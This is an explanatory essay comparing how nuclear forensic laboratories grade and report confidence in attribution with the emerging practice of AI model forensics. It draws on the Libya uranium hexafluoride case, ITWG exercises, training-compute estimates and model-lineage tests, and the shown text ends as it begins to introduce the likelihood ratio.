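# Graded confidence in nuclear attribution and how to report findings about AI models

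## What nuclear forensics and AI model forensics try to establish

In nuclear forensics, analysts examine nuclear or other radioactive material to learn what it is, how and when it was made, and where it came from. In AI model forensics, a younger field, analysts examine an AI model, usually after its release, to learn what went into making it. Analysts in both fields are rarely certain of their conclusions, and their readers are often officials who must decide whether to act anyway. For example, a laboratory may conclude that a sample probably came from one of three plants, and a minister must then decide whether to summon an ambassador.

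Nuclear laboratories and intelligence agencies have had decades to work out how to word such reports. As far as published work from 2026 shows, AI analysts have no established standard for wording theirs.

### Nuclear forensics

Nuclear forensics developed in response to smuggling, according to *Nuclear Forensics in Support of Investigations*, a 2015 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency. In the mid-1990s states began to report more nuclear and radioactive material outside official control, and investigators needed to know its history. From January 1993 to December 2013, states reported 2,477 confirmed incidents to the agency's database. Sixteen of these were criminal cases, such as unauthorized possession, that involved plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the materials used in nuclear bombs.

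A typical case starts with a package containing a little uranium at a border crossing. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States uses this example and lists what investigators then want to know: what the material is, where it came from, whether it is dangerous and whether it is part of a larger threat (PNNL, 2026). A plain-language introduction to the field by the IAEA adds the question "Who is responsible for the loss?", which measuring the uranium cannot answer by itself.

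Much of the laboratory work concerns isotopes, the variants of an element that differ in mass. The proportion of uranium-235 helps to show whether the material suits a reactor or a weapon, and uranium-236 can show that it has already been inside a reactor. Isotopes also give an age. Caesium-137, which turns up in industrial radiation sources, decays into stable barium-137 with a half-life of about 30 years. Purifying the caesium removes the barium, which then builds up again at a known rate. If R is the number of barium-137 atoms for each remaining caesium-137 atom, the time since purification is

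t = 30 × log₂(1 + R) years,

so a sample with R = 0.26 is about ten years old. The formula assumes that the purification removed all the barium. If some stayed behind, the sample will look older than it is, and an honest report has to mention that.

A nuclear test leaves other evidence. The explosion creates radioactive debris, and gases such as xenon can seep out of even a deep underground test and drift to a distant monitoring station. The explosion also produces seismic waves. Seismologists locate the event from when the waves reach different stations, estimate its size from their strength, and use the mix of wave types to tell an explosion from an earthquake. Analysts still need the debris or gas to establish that the explosion was nuclear, because a large enough chemical explosion shakes the ground in much the same way.

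The IAEA warns laboratories to expect officials to ask for findings well before the analysis is complete, and laboratories rehearse for this. In an exercise that ended in May 2026, 27 laboratories received four uranium-bearing materials from an invented criminal case. According to PNNL, each laboratory had to report after 24 hours, one week and two months.

### AI model forensics

"AI forensics" often means using AI to help detectives, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use the term for investigations of AI systems themselves. They focus on investigations that follow an incident, such as a financial assistant steering clients toward a fraud. An analyst who checks a newly released model against a law or an agreement has a narrower job but faces many of the same difficulties.

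A language model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called *weights*. They set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next, and training adjusts them until the model predicts its training text well. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them as *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and examine. Publication is irreversible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded over 3 million times a month from a single site, with no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they have.

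With the weights in hand, an analyst can count them, see how the network fits together, compare it layer by layer with other models, run it on any input and train it further. The training data and the training logs usually stay with the developer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun sort investigations by access: white-box investigators hold the model's internals and its training records, grey-box investigators hold the logs and settings of a deployed system, and black-box investigators see only inputs and outputs. An open-weight release doesn't quite fit any of these, because it comes with the internals and without most of the history. (They allow for this, and describe the categories as idealized.)

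Two questions about such a model matter most for a law or an international agreement. One is how much *training compute* went into it, meaning the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP. Lawmakers use this number as a rough stand-in for how capable, and so how risky, a model may be. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Analysts commonly estimate training compute by multiplying six by the number of weights and by the amount of training text. Anyone can count the weights in a published file, but the amount of text has to be learned from another source, and much of the uncertainty in the estimate comes from that figure.

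The other question is *lineage*, or whether the weights derive from another model's weights. Casper and colleagues phrase it as "What model is this?" and also ask what modifications the model has undergone since its release. The answer can determine whether a licence applies or whether a known security flaw has carried over. Lineage also matters for rules based on training compute. A company that trains someone else's model a little further uses very little compute, yet its product keeps most of the capabilities gained in the original, much larger run. A rule that counted only the second company's compute would leave out the original run.

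Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, are pessimistic about how much analysts can establish from the model alone. They listed questions that arise in criminal cases involving AI and judged whether existing forensic techniques could answer them. They concluded that investigators need new techniques to determine whether a model is the product of theft, and they advise examining the model itself only as a last resort, after ordinary documents such as audit results and version histories. This advice is sensible for a prosecutor with a search warrant but not much use to an analyst who has a foreign company's model weights and little else.

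The verdict also seems too pessimistic if applied to lineage. Theft is harder to show than descent because it also depends on permission, and Casper and colleagues point to statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a milder assessment of such methods, saying that people can circumvent them but that they are still informative in many cases.

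Unlike seized uranium, which usually arrives unlabeled, a released model normally carries its publisher's name. That name identifies the company responsible for the release, but it can mislead readers about where the weights originated. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* examines NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which, according to public documentation, have base weights from the Qwen family, developed by the Chinese company Alibaba.

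### The basic terms

Suppose a driver returns to a parked car and finds a scrape in the door with a flake of blue paint in it.

*Characterization* means measuring and describing a sample or model without saying who made it. A technician characterizes the flake by reporting that it has four layers and how thick each one is. Counting a model's weights and describing its network is the same kind of work.

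A *signature* is a measurable feature, or a set of them, that helps tell one origin or production process from another. In car paint, the order of the layers is a decent signature if manufacturers differ in it, but the colour is a bad one because many cars share it. A shared tokenizer, the component that cuts text into pieces before a model reads it, is similarly weak evidence that two models are related. StableLM and Pythia share one, but neither model's weights derive from the other's. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) uses this pair to explain why the toolkit's designers left tokenizers out of its score. A single measurement seldom identifies a nuclear sample either, and the IAEA recommends combining several.

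The technician next compares the layers with a collection of known paints, which forensic workers call a *reference library*. The conclusion from this comparison is a *finding*. For example, the technician might conclude that the flake could have come from one manufacturer's vans of 2015 to 2018 (an inclusion) and could not have come from the neighbour's hatchback (an exclusion). An exclusion can be useful even when the origin stays unknown, because it narrows the search.

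*Attribution* means naming who is responsible, in this case the plumber at number 12. The driver can't identify the plumber from paint chemistry alone, and also needs the dent in his bumper and the account of the neighbour who watched him reverse. In the nuclear case, the responsible party may be a facility, an organization or a state, and the extra evidence may come from police or intelligence services.

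The terms readers confuse most easily are *probability* and *confidence*. Probability is how likely a claim is to be true (intelligence documents tend to say "likelihood"). Confidence is how solid the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment are. Suppose a commuter who has taken the 8:15 train for ten years and a tourist who has read one online review both put the chance of a delay at 30%. The commuter is entitled to far more confidence, so one late train should change the tourist's estimate a lot and the commuter's hardly at all. Nuclear laboratories use "confidence" more loosely. When the IAEA writes of increased confidence in associating a sample with a known class of material, the word refers partly to how likely the association is and partly to how solid the evidence for it is.

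### Two ways to misread a finding

*Overreading* is treating a finding as more certain, or wider in scope, than the original report stated. For example, a laboratory might report that some seized uranium is consistent with the output of three plants, two in country A and one in country B. An aide shortens this to "consistent with country A" for a briefing, and the minister then tells reporters that scientists have traced the uranium to country A. No one has lied, exactly, but the minister's claim leaves out country B and the possibility that the uranium came from a plant missing from the reference library.

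The opposite error is to dismiss a sound finding because it is hedged. Suppose an agreement sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and analysts estimate that training a new model took between 2 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵. They explain that the range is wide because the developer never disclosed how much text it used. An official reads this, concludes that the analysts don't know whether the model crossed the threshold, and files the report away. But even the bottom of the range is twice the threshold, so the analysts were unsure only about how far the model exceeded it.

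Dehghantanha and Homayoun address both errors when they ask for reports in which confidence is "neither overstated nor lost". The obvious way to prevent one error can make the other more likely. An author who has seen the press exaggerate a finding will add caveats to the next report, and those caveats give a busy reader more reasons to disregard it.

### The state of AI reporting standards

Dehghantanha and Homayoun write that AI model forensics has less mature standards than the forensics of disks or computer memory, and that black-box reports in particular lack agreed evidentiary standards and a clear vocabulary for uncertainty. They sketch a graded report using an invented fraud case, in which a company rates each claim by the access behind it: high confidence for the cause that the model's developer traced in the training data, medium for the company's own reconstruction from its logs,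 and low for behaviour that outsiders observed in a model that has since changed. This is a reasonable start, but access is a crude guide to confidence, because an analyst with full access can still reason badly and some things are plain from the outside. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their workflow a first scaffold and say that nobody has yet evaluated it across real investigations.

Several documents are further from a reporting standard than they sound. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Traceability of AI Models* (2024), from the European telecommunications standards body, covers topics such as watermarks and ownership checks. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025), from the US standards institute, proposes templates for documenting datasets and models. A draft from a W3C Community Group describes AI models used as forensic tools, the other meaning of "AI forensics".

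The nearest thing to a standard is the *Model Provenance Constitution* from Cisco, the network equipment company. Cisco says the industry has no consistent answer to when one model counts as derived from another, and it published the document to supply one. The document covers lineage but not compute. It defines provenance by the history of the weights, so a shared design or tokenizer doesn't count. It accepts official documentation, direct checks of the weights, or reputable third-party analysis as evidence of a link. It also counts *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs without copying any weights. Many people would not call that lineage, so two careful analysts could agree on every fact about a pair of models and still disagree about whether they are "related".

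Cisco's rule for doubtful cases is more of a problem, because it labels two models independent when the evidence is ambiguous. Cisco reasons that a false link can lead directly to a licensing accusation, while other checks will catch a missed link. That may suit a company screening thousands of models. But in a report to a government, "independent" could mean either that the tests had distinguished the two models or that the results were inconclusive, and the official reading it could not tell which.

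## Separating what a sample is from who is responsible

The IAEA guide divides the work of tracing a seized sample to a possible culprit into five stages: analysis, comparison, interpretation, findings and conclusions. Investigators reach conclusions only after combining the findings with other evidence. Each stage supports a different kind of claim, and each kind can be wrong for different reasons.

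### From measurement to attribution

Analysis produces measurements, such as "the uranium in the sample contains 0.7 percent uranium-235", an example from the handbook chapter *Nuclear Forensics* (Mayer and Glaser, 2015). If this is false, someone misread an instrument, contaminated the sample or mixed it up with another one.

Analysts next compare their measurements with reference data. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235 in almost every mine, so finding that proportion in a sample suggests that the material has not been enriched but doesn't show which mine it came from. To narrow down the origin, analysts look at features such as the pattern of impurities. Mayer and Glaser call this a comparative signature because it means little without a reference. They contrast it with predictive signatures, such as the decay products that reveal a sample's age, which analysts can interpret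 without a reference. According to the IAEA, references can come from earlier analyses or from models of the physics and chemistry of production.

Interpretation explains why the sample looks the way it does. The laboratory may need outside experts for this, since the person who runs the mass spectrometer doesn't necessarily know how uranium mills cleaned their ore in the 1970s. The work is also iterative. Analysts use a comparison to choose a further measurement, use the result to rule out another production process, and then compare again.

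The result is a finding, such as Mayer and Glaser's example that the impurity pattern "is consistent with natural uranium mined from sandstone deposits". This finding can be false even if every measurement was right, for instance because the library contains too few deposits of other kinds. It also doesn't identify a country, because many countries have sandstone. The IAEA expects findings to address the type of material, its possible origin and how it was probably produced.

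A sentence from the last stage, attribution, might read "a foreman took the material from the mill in March and sold it to a dealer". This could be false even if the laboratory made no mistakes, because the dealer might have lied to the police.

Mayer and Glaser describe two smuggling cases in which much remained unknown after good laboratory work. In August 1994, German authorities arrested a passenger arriving at Munich airport from Moscow with 363 grams of plutonium in his suitcase. About 87% of it was plutonium-239, which is close to weapon grade, and its age pointed to production at the end of 1979, give or take half a year. The grains were much finer than those in reference samples from a German fuel plant, so a different process had probably produced them. The isotopes were consistent with Russian RBMK reactors (the Chernobyl type), and other results clearly excluded Western light-water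 reactors. But nobody ever fully resolved the case, which involved people in Germany, Russia and Spain. The German government spent two years investigating the role of its own foreign intelligence service.

In the other case, from 1999, a driver at the Turkish-Bulgarian border had 10 grams of highly enriched uranium in a lead container in his car. After nine months of analysis, scientists knew that the uranium came from reprocessed reactor fuel and that it had originally contained about 90% uranium-235. They still couldn't identify its original source or the point at which its lawful owner had lost control of it.

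### Why exclusion is often firmer

A sample that matches a plant's products could have come from that plant or from any other plant with similar products. A mismatch is more decisive because a single feature can rule out a plant. If a factory has only ever made fuel pellets 9 millimetres wide and a seized pellet measures 11, the pellet did not come from that factory, however well everything else fits.

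If 200 plants could have produced a sample and one in twenty leaves a particular impurity pattern, finding that pattern rules out about 190 plants. Analysts can say firmly that those plants didn't produce the sample, but they can say only that each of the remaining ten or so might have. Mayer and Glaser describe narrowing the list step by step as a standard method of interpretation, and note that one-to-one matching, as with fingerprints, is rather unusual in nuclear work.

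This is also why the IAEA guide advises that examinations that can identify an individual, such as DNA analysis, should generally come before those that can identify only a class, such as shoe prints. But a class result becomes more valuable when investigators have already narrowed the possibilities by other means. If the police suspect two factories and the sample excludes one, it no longer matters much that a hundred other factories would have matched.

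Analysts need an accurate description of a source to exclude it reliably. If a factory changed its tooling in 1985 and the reference library holds only its pellets from 1990, analysts will wrongly rule it out as the source of a pellet it made before the change. They can make the same mistake when the samples on file don't cover the full range of what a mine or plant produces.

If the reference library has no sample from a source, analysts can neither match the unknown material to that source nor rule the source out by direct comparison. If they correctly exclude every source in the library, they know only that the material came from somewhere else.

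The gaps are unlikely to be random, either. Mayer and Glaser point out that the states most willing to help build databases are the least likely to hand nuclear material to others for illicit purposes. A state that planned to do so would try to use material that isn't in any database. *Nuclear Forensics*, a 2008 report from the American Physical Society and AAAS, argues that even an incomplete library is worth building because it could at least eliminate some potential sources.

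### How institutions divide the work

Governments and international bodies have built a version of this separation into their organization, although they draw the line in different places.

In the United States, laboratories analyze the sample and investigators work out who is responsible. The National Research Council's *Nuclear Forensics* (2010) lists what a president would ask about intercepted material, including what it is, whose it is, who had it, whether they had help and whether there is more. Laboratories can help establish what the material is and how, when and possibly where it was made. The president depends largely on law enforcement and intelligence agencies for the rest. According to the American Physical Society and AAAS, the laboratories deliver their results to the FBI, which is the lead agency for domestic nuclear events. The FBI and its partners can then add evidence from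 the vehicle's registration, the suspects' histories and the groups they belong to.

The arrangement has been disorganised. In 2010 the National Research Council found that technical staff learned "only anecdotally" what senior decision makers wanted from them. The National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021) describes a presidential memorandum of January 2021 that moved several coordinating roles from the Department of Homeland Security to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the nuclear weapons programme. The committee still found that no single body set funding priorities across the agencies. It also said that the quality of the work matters because the United States may need it to avoid retaliating against the wrong country.

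The IAEA's Statute makes this division a legal one. Under Article XII, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report on to the Board of Governors, a body of member states. The Board calls on the state to remedy any non-compliance it finds, and reports it to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. Inspectors can therefore report non-compliance, but only the Board makes the formal finding.

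Libya's case followed this path. In February 2004 the Director General told the Board what Libya had failed to report, including imports of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich. In March the Board found Libya in non-compliance. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement* (2011), a resolution of the member states' General Conference, likewise recalls the steps that led the Board "to find" North Korea in non-compliance.

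The agency's staff use more cautious terms, which describe a state's account without passing judgment on the state. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), a later report on Libya, calls an account "consistent" if it is coherent and agrees with everything the agency knows. It calls an account "not inconsistent" if the agency has too little information to confirm it but nothing credible against it.

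Dividing the roles settles who gives the verdict, but the IAEA's Board still needs a clear standard for reaching it, and its verdicts haven't been uniform. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, complains in *Exposing nuclear non-compliance* that the meaning of "non-compliance" was still in dispute more than 35 years after the agency adopted its model safeguards agreement. He writes that Iran sought to exploit inconsistencies in how the agency had reported violations by Iran, Libya, South Korea and Egypt.

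The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty gives the technical staff an even narrower role. Under its Protocol, an International Data Centre processes the readings from monitoring stations and sends the results to every member state, but the states make the final judgment about the nature of any event. The data centre therefore doesn't formally rule on whether an explosion was nuclear or who carried it out.

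The treaty does let technical staff come closer to attribution during an on-site inspection. The inspectors' task is to clarify whether a nuclear explosion took place in violation of the treaty and, as far as possible, gather facts that might help identify the violator. An Executive Council of member states then reviews their report and considers whether anyone broke the treaty.

For most tests, the responsible state would be easy to identify, because an underground explosion happens on some state's territory. Mayer and Glaser describe an exception. In September 1979, an American satellite detected a flash over the South Atlantic that looked like a nuclear test. No country claimed it, and searches for debris by aircraft and other collectors found no direct forensic evidence. Mayer and Glaser consider a secret Israeli test the most plausible explanation, but that judgment rests on motives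 and capabilities as much as on the flash.

### The uranium hexafluoride in Libya

When Libya renounced its weapons programme in December 2003, it had uranium hexafluoride bought through the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. Two small cylinders had arrived in September 2000 and a large one in February 2001, together holding about two tonnes. The IAEA still listed the origin of this material as an open issue in August 2004.

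Pakistan was the first suspected source of Libya's uranium. A Malaysian police report, citing American and British intelligence officials, described a shipment from there in 2001. By May 2004 suspicion had shifted to North Korea, but an official quoted in Fox News' *North Korea May Have Supplied Libya's Uranium* said only that it "might have been" the source. An IAEA official told the Arms Control Association's magazine that the agency had "uncorroborated information" pointing to North Korea but no "proof".

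In early February 2005, American newspapers reported that government scientists had linked Libya's uranium to North Korea. According to the New York Times account, reposted as Electricity Forum's *Tests Said to Tie Deal on Uranium to North Korea*, tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had ruled out Pakistan and other suspect countries. One official said, "with a certainty of 90 percent or better, this stuff's from North Korea". The Washington Post instead reported that the containers carried traces of plutonium from Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site. The Washington Times (2005) also reported radioactive traces from Yongbyon, and wrote that analysts thought Libya had "likely" received material processed in North Korea. Writing on the day's news in *North Korea Sold UF6 to Libya*, the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis (2005) noted that the New York Times and the Post described different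 scientific evidence, although his own title stated the sale without a hedge.

The argument about the uranium itself worked by elimination. Uranium-234 is a rare isotope whose share differs between deposits. According to experts quoted in the newspapers, analysts could compare its share in the Libyan material with samples from around the world. They had no known sample from North Korea, but the sources they had on file didn't match, so they concluded that the uranium came from North Korea.

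Wolfsthal (2005) disputed both parts of this argument days later in *Not So Fast*, a response for the Carnegie Endowment. The uranium could have come from a mine that the United States had never sampled. The exclusions were also doubtful, because technical experts had confirmed that the share of uranium-234 can vary greatly within one mine and even within one sample of ore. The source might therefore still be Pakistan or another sampled country.

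Some invented numbers show how much the elimination argument depends on what the analyst believed beforehand. Suppose an analyst initially gives Pakistan a probability of 50%, all other sampled sources 20%, North Korea 20% and all other unsampled sources 10%. If the tests rule out every sampled source without error, the probability for North Korea rises to

20 / (20 + 10) ≈ 67%.

It can't rise further, because the tests measured nothing about North Korean uranium. Now suppose the tests wrongly rule out the true source one time in ten when that source is on file. Seven of the original 70 points then survive, and the probability for North Korea is

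20 / (20 + 10 + 7) ≈ 54%.

Assume that uranium from an unsampled source never matches a sampled one by chance. To reach 90% confidence in North Korea just by eliminating the sampled sources without error, the analyst would have to start by believing that North Korea was nine times as probable as all the other unsampled sources combined. That belief might have been reasonable in 2005, but it would have come from intelligence about North Korea, and Oak Ridge's measurements could not have provided it.

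The plutonium traces were a more direct link, if the match was sound. Wolfsthal accepted that they suggested some connection between North Korea and Libya, possibly through an intermediary such as Pakistan. He also pointed out that uranium hexafluoride containers travel in outer packaging that shippers use for other things, so the traces could have come from cross-contamination. The canisters could also have started somewhere else and passed through North Korea.

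Much of the trouble comes from the phrase "from North Korea", which can mean that the ore came from a North Korean mine, that a North Korean plant turned the ore into uranium hexafluoride, or that the container had once been in North Korea. The uranium-234 comparison is mainly evidence about the ore, and the plutonium is evidence about the container. Neither measurement directly established the politically important accusation, that North Korea had made the compound and supplied it. To support that accusation, the Post's official reasoned that North Korea would probably have produced much of its uranium hexafluoride at Yongbyon. Wolfsthal replied that nobody outside knew for certain that it could produce any.

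American officials had meanwhile briefed China and South Korea on the evidence, and Wolfsthal worried that they were overstating it. China was already sceptical about a North Korean enrichment programme, and he feared that its trust would be hard to regain if the claim did not hold up.

In 2008, the IAEA still had not worked out where Libya's imported uranium hexafluoride came from (Los Angeles Times, 2008). It nevertheless told its Board that the issues it had raised about Libya were no longer outstanding. Libya's duty to report the imports didn't depend on who had sold them. In September 2011, the agency judged that the material in the cylinder shipped in 2001 had "very likely" originated in North Korea, and took this as a sign that the country could make uranium hexafluoride before 2001. Albright and Brannan (2011), in *ISIS Analysis of IAEA Safeguards Report*, observed that the agency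 had never before addressed the matter so directly. By then North Korea had also shown a visiting American scientist a centrifuge plant at Yongbyon, which made the old doubts about its enrichment programme look weaker.

The official in 2005 was therefore probably right about the source, at least of the large cylinder. But the elimination argument, as the newspapers described it, was weak whether or not its conclusion was true. The classified case may have been better. The hedge was lost again in 2011, when the agency appears to have said without qualification that North Korea passed the material on, according to *Iran's Nuclear Experiments Raise Alarm at U.N. Agency*, a press story reposted by India Environment Portal.

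### Is the boundary real?

Mayer and Glaser themselves call the boundary between forensics and attribution "blurry", and there is a good argument that it hardly exists. The questions that the IAEA sets for a finding already include one about possible origin. A report that says plutonium is consistent with a Russian type of reactor points to Russia, even if it goes on to say that other evidence is necessary. Outside information also enters the laboratory early, because analysts choose what to measure partly from circumstantial clues and the investigating authority's questions. A team that has heard the police suspect Russia may well start with the tests that bear on Russian reactors.

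Where a sample came from and who is responsible for it are separate questions. By 1979, when the Munich plutonium was produced, the Soviet Union was running RBMK reactors in what are now Russia and Ukraine, so the reactor type alone didn't show which present-day country the plutonium came from. Mayer and Glaser ask how, even after tracing material to a particular site, anyone could tell whether the state had handed it over or merely failed to guard it. The United States and Russia hold more than 90% of the world's highly enriched uranium, so stolen material could quite possibly come from one of them without that government having wanted anyone to have it.

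The better reply to the objection is that laboratories will discuss origin and use outside information, so they should record where they used it. The IAEA wants a final report to identify all the data and other information behind the assessment and to describe the assumptions. It should also list any data that don't fit, with the reasons for discounting them. A reader can then set aside the intelligence and see how much of the finding the other evidence supports. Newspaper readers in February 2005 couldn't tell how much of the "90 percent or better" figure came from the isotopes and how much from what American officials already believed about North Korea.

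## How nuclear laboratories grade a finding

When a laboratory tells an official that it is "highly confident", it could mean confident in the instrument's measurement or in the analysts' interpretation of that measurement. The IAEA guide treats these separately and gives three sources of confidence for each.

### Confidence in measurements and in their interpretation

Confidence in a measurement comes from three sources. The first is a *validated method*, one that analysts have shown to work for this kind of material and for the quantity they want to measure. The second is *certified reference materials*, samples of known composition that a laboratory can measure to check that its instruments are accurate. The third is *demonstrated competence*, evidence that the people doing the work can do it properly.

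Confidence in an interpretation depends on how well the analysts have stated the uncertainty in each measurement and in their comparisons with known classes of material, and on whether they have considered other explanations. For example, an analyst who finds uranium-236 in a powder might conclude that the powder came from reprocessed reactor fuel. But an enrichment plant that once handled reprocessed uranium can leave traces of uranium-236 in later batches of fresh uranium, so the conclusion could be wrong even if the measurement is excellent. In a good report, the analyst explains why they rejected contamination or says that it remains possible.

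The IAEA recommends combining several measurements. This raises confidence only if the results could have disagreed, so two microscope images of the same crack do not count as two independent pieces of evidence.

The IAEA asks laboratories to report their confidence clearly, but its guidance on findings doesn't include a scale. The Nuclear Forensics International Technical Working Group (ITWG), an informal association of practitioners founded in the mid-1990s, has developed one called the *Graded Decision Framework*. The group had laboratories use it in one of its Collaborative Materials Exercises, a series of invented criminal cases that includes the 2026 exercise.

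The organizers use material from real nuclear processes instead of purified reference standards. Schwantes, Mayer and colleagues (2013) explain in *Nuclear Forensics International Technical Working Group (ITWG) Exercise Task Group* that real material has irregularities that can be clues to its history.

### Two pellets made from the same powders

In the scenario for the fifth exercise, which ended in 2017, a radiation alarm at a steel mill led police to a uranium pellet in a load of scrap metal driven by Jack Smith. Six months later, border guards found another pellet in a parcel van driven by his brother John. Investigators wanted to know whether the pellets were related and which of two suspect facilities they had come from. *State of practice and emerging application of analytical techniques* (Taylor, Higginson and colleagues, 2019) describes what laboratories from 19 countries and one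 multinational organization found using more than 30 techniques.

France's atomic energy commission supplied the pellets, which were designed to be difficult to analyze. Both contained the same two uranium oxide powders, one with 4.5% uranium-235 and the other with 0.3%, blended to average about 1%. Pellet A was pressed twice, with higher pressure the second time, as is typical of commercial reactor fuel, while pellet B was made by a process from the late 1970s that used lower pressure for the second pressing.

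Bulk isotopic analysis, which measures the average composition of a piece of the sample, is usually one of the best ways to tell nuclear materials apart. Here it could not separate A from B. Dating couldn't either. The laboratories' results agreed well with March 2012, when the powders were processed, but both pellets contained the same powders. (The pressing happened in May 2014, so a reader who took the "age" of a pellet to mean the date of its manufacture would have been two years out.)

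Under a microscope, pellet A had a solid structure and looked machined or polished, while pellet B was full of cracks. Seventeen laboratories reported such features, and most concluded that the makers had processed the pellets differently.

The most striking evidence came from individual particles. A laboratory code-named Tulip (the organizers used flower names to keep participants anonymous) analyzed them with secondary ion mass spectrometry, in which a beam of ions knocks atoms off a particle and an instrument sorts them by mass. In pellet A, Tulip found an average of 1% uranium-235 and no sign of blending. In pellet B, about 90% of the uranium particles had 0.3% uranium-235 and the other 10% had about 4.5%. The two powders in pellet B had never fully mixed, so Tulip could roughly determine the enrichment of each.

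It hadn't quite recovered the recipe, though. If 10% of the uranium had come from the enriched powder, the pellet's average would have been

0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 4.5% = 0.72%,

and reaching 1% takes one part in six. The likely explanation is that a count of particles doesn't measure mass. The enriched particles may have been larger, or the swab may have picked up too few of them. So Tulip's result was very good evidence that pellet B was a blend and poorer evidence of the proportions.

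Two other methods supported this finding. A laboratory called Hyacinth vaporized tiny spots of pellet B with a laser and found regions with 0.39% and 4.6% uranium-235. Another laboratory, Peony, laid the pellets against a plate that records radiation and saw separate enriched patches in B but none in A. These methods work on different physical principles, so their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two microscopes would be.

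The exercise also revealed more ordinary problems. The makers had added alumina to the pellets, so aluminium should have been a useful signature, but the laboratories' aluminium results were too inconsistent to use. Some laboratories later reported that they had struggled to dissolve the samples completely. The IAEA wants methods validated for the material being examined because a method that works well on one material can fail on another. The laboratories all measured masses consistent with the manufacturer's, but the uncertainties they claimed ranged from 0.0001 to 0.02 grams, a factor of 200.

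Outsiders can learn little from these exercises about any particular laboratory's competence, because ITWG keeps individual results confidential. Taylor and colleagues describe the exercises as learning experiences, not performance tests. This probably encourages laboratories to take part and to be frank about their mistakes, but a minister who receives a laboratory's report can't look up how often that laboratory has been wrong.

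### "Conclusive" and "suggestive"

One objective of the fifth exercise was for laboratories to use the Graded Decision Framework when reporting to the coordinator. Taylor and colleagues name the framework but don't list or define its levels. In their own conclusions, they grade evidence that a sample does or doesn't belong to a group as either "conclusive" or "suggestive".

They class particle analysis and the radiation images as conclusive, and bulk trace-element measurements as suggestive. Bulk isotopic analysis, usually the main evidence, was not conclusive in this case. Taylor and colleagues sensibly conclude that the useful characteristics depend on the material and the question. This is a reason to grade each finding rather than the technique behind it.

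Without definitions, an outsider can't easily check whether a grade was deserved. Taylor and colleagues also list hardness measurements as conclusive. The one laboratory whose figures they give measured 6.24 ± 0.32 gigapascals for pellet A and 5.79 ± 0.34 for pellet B, and these ranges overlap. If the ± figures are the uncertainty of each average, the evidence for a difference is rather weak. If they show how much individual grains varied, the laboratory may have known the averages much more precisely, and the grade could be fair. A reader needs to know which is the case and how large a difference has to be before it counts as conclusive.

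A further problem is that the particle results establish only that A and B had different processing histories. The investigators were asking about facilities, and a facility can run more than one process. All the laboratories that measured the pellets' dimensions found that they differed, and Taylor and colleagues took this to suggest that the pellets came from different facilities as well as being manufactured differently. Outside the fictional scenario, however, one supplier had provided both pellets.

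Taylor and colleagues are not entirely consistent on this point. They warn early on that it might have been impossible to decisively identify or exclude one of the two facilities, but conclude that physical examination and trace elements allowed laboratories to determine the facility in the scenario. A laboratory could avoid this confusion by attaching each grade to a full sentence, such as "conclusive evidence that A and B went through different pressing processes; suggestive evidence that they came from different facilities".

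### Reports after a day, a week and two months

The IAEA's three reporting deadlines follow from how long the techniques take. On the first day, analysts can measure radiation, weigh and photograph the sample, and estimate its uranium-235 content from the gamma rays it emits, all without damaging it. Within a week they can usually add electron microscopy and mass spectrometry. Dating and the slower chemical analyses belong in the two-month report. In the fifth exercise, many laboratories identified the pellets as uranium dioxide within 24 hours, partly from their density. Only eight had trace-element results after a week, and eleven more had them by the end.

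A first report on those pellets might have stated that they had similar uranium-235 content and were consistent with a common source. The final report would have added that their makers processed them differently. Both statements are correct, because the powder in the pellets came from the same source. But an official who read only the first report might already have told a colleague that the brothers got their pellets from the same place.

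The IAEA wants preliminary reports to give the findings, the confidence in them, the key assumptions, and the alternative explanations that are still credible. Ideally, it adds, laboratories should already have a method for expressing confidence in preliminary results. It would also help if each report stated which pending measurement could overturn the finding, because "low confidence" on the first day may only mean that the mass spectrometer is still running. In the final report, it means that the evidence is poor and unlikely to improve soon.

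Whether laboratories need later measurements depends on the question, however. In the sixth exercise, laboratories compared samples that included depleted uranium metal with each other and with an invented library of declared holdings. Schwantes (2022) reports in *Celestial Skónis* that gamma measurements were the only widely used technique that could categorize the material within 24 hours without damaging it. After a week they were still more accurate than mass spectrometry for several isotopes, but by two months mass spectrometry was the most accurate for most of them. The laboratories didn't need this extra precision to conclude that two of the samples were linked, but they did need it to confirm "with high confidence" that those samples were consistent with the library.

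In the American version of the 2026 exercise, the eighth in the series, a celebrity received a threatening note and some radioactive material. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *What happened when a mock nuclear security crime met its match* (2026), its team delivered a first report within 24 hours and completed a full destructive analysis within two months. The laboratory has published one result, from an analysis of single particles, in which analysts found uranium silicide in aluminium with traces of titanium. It describes the material as consistent with specific types of nuclear fuel, which indicates what the material is and how someone probably made it, but it does not name a facility.

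PNNL, which helped lead the exercise, adds that 17 law enforcement agencies took part and that participants could also examine conventional evidence, including shell casings, fingerprints and chinchilla hair. Neither laboratory has described how participants graded their findings, so these accounts don't show whether grading has improved since 2017.

### The likelihood ratio

Forensic scientists who work with glass, fibres or DNA have a more exact way to grade evidence. They take two rival explanations, ask how probable the evidence would be under each, and divide one probability by the other. The result is the *likelihood ratio*:

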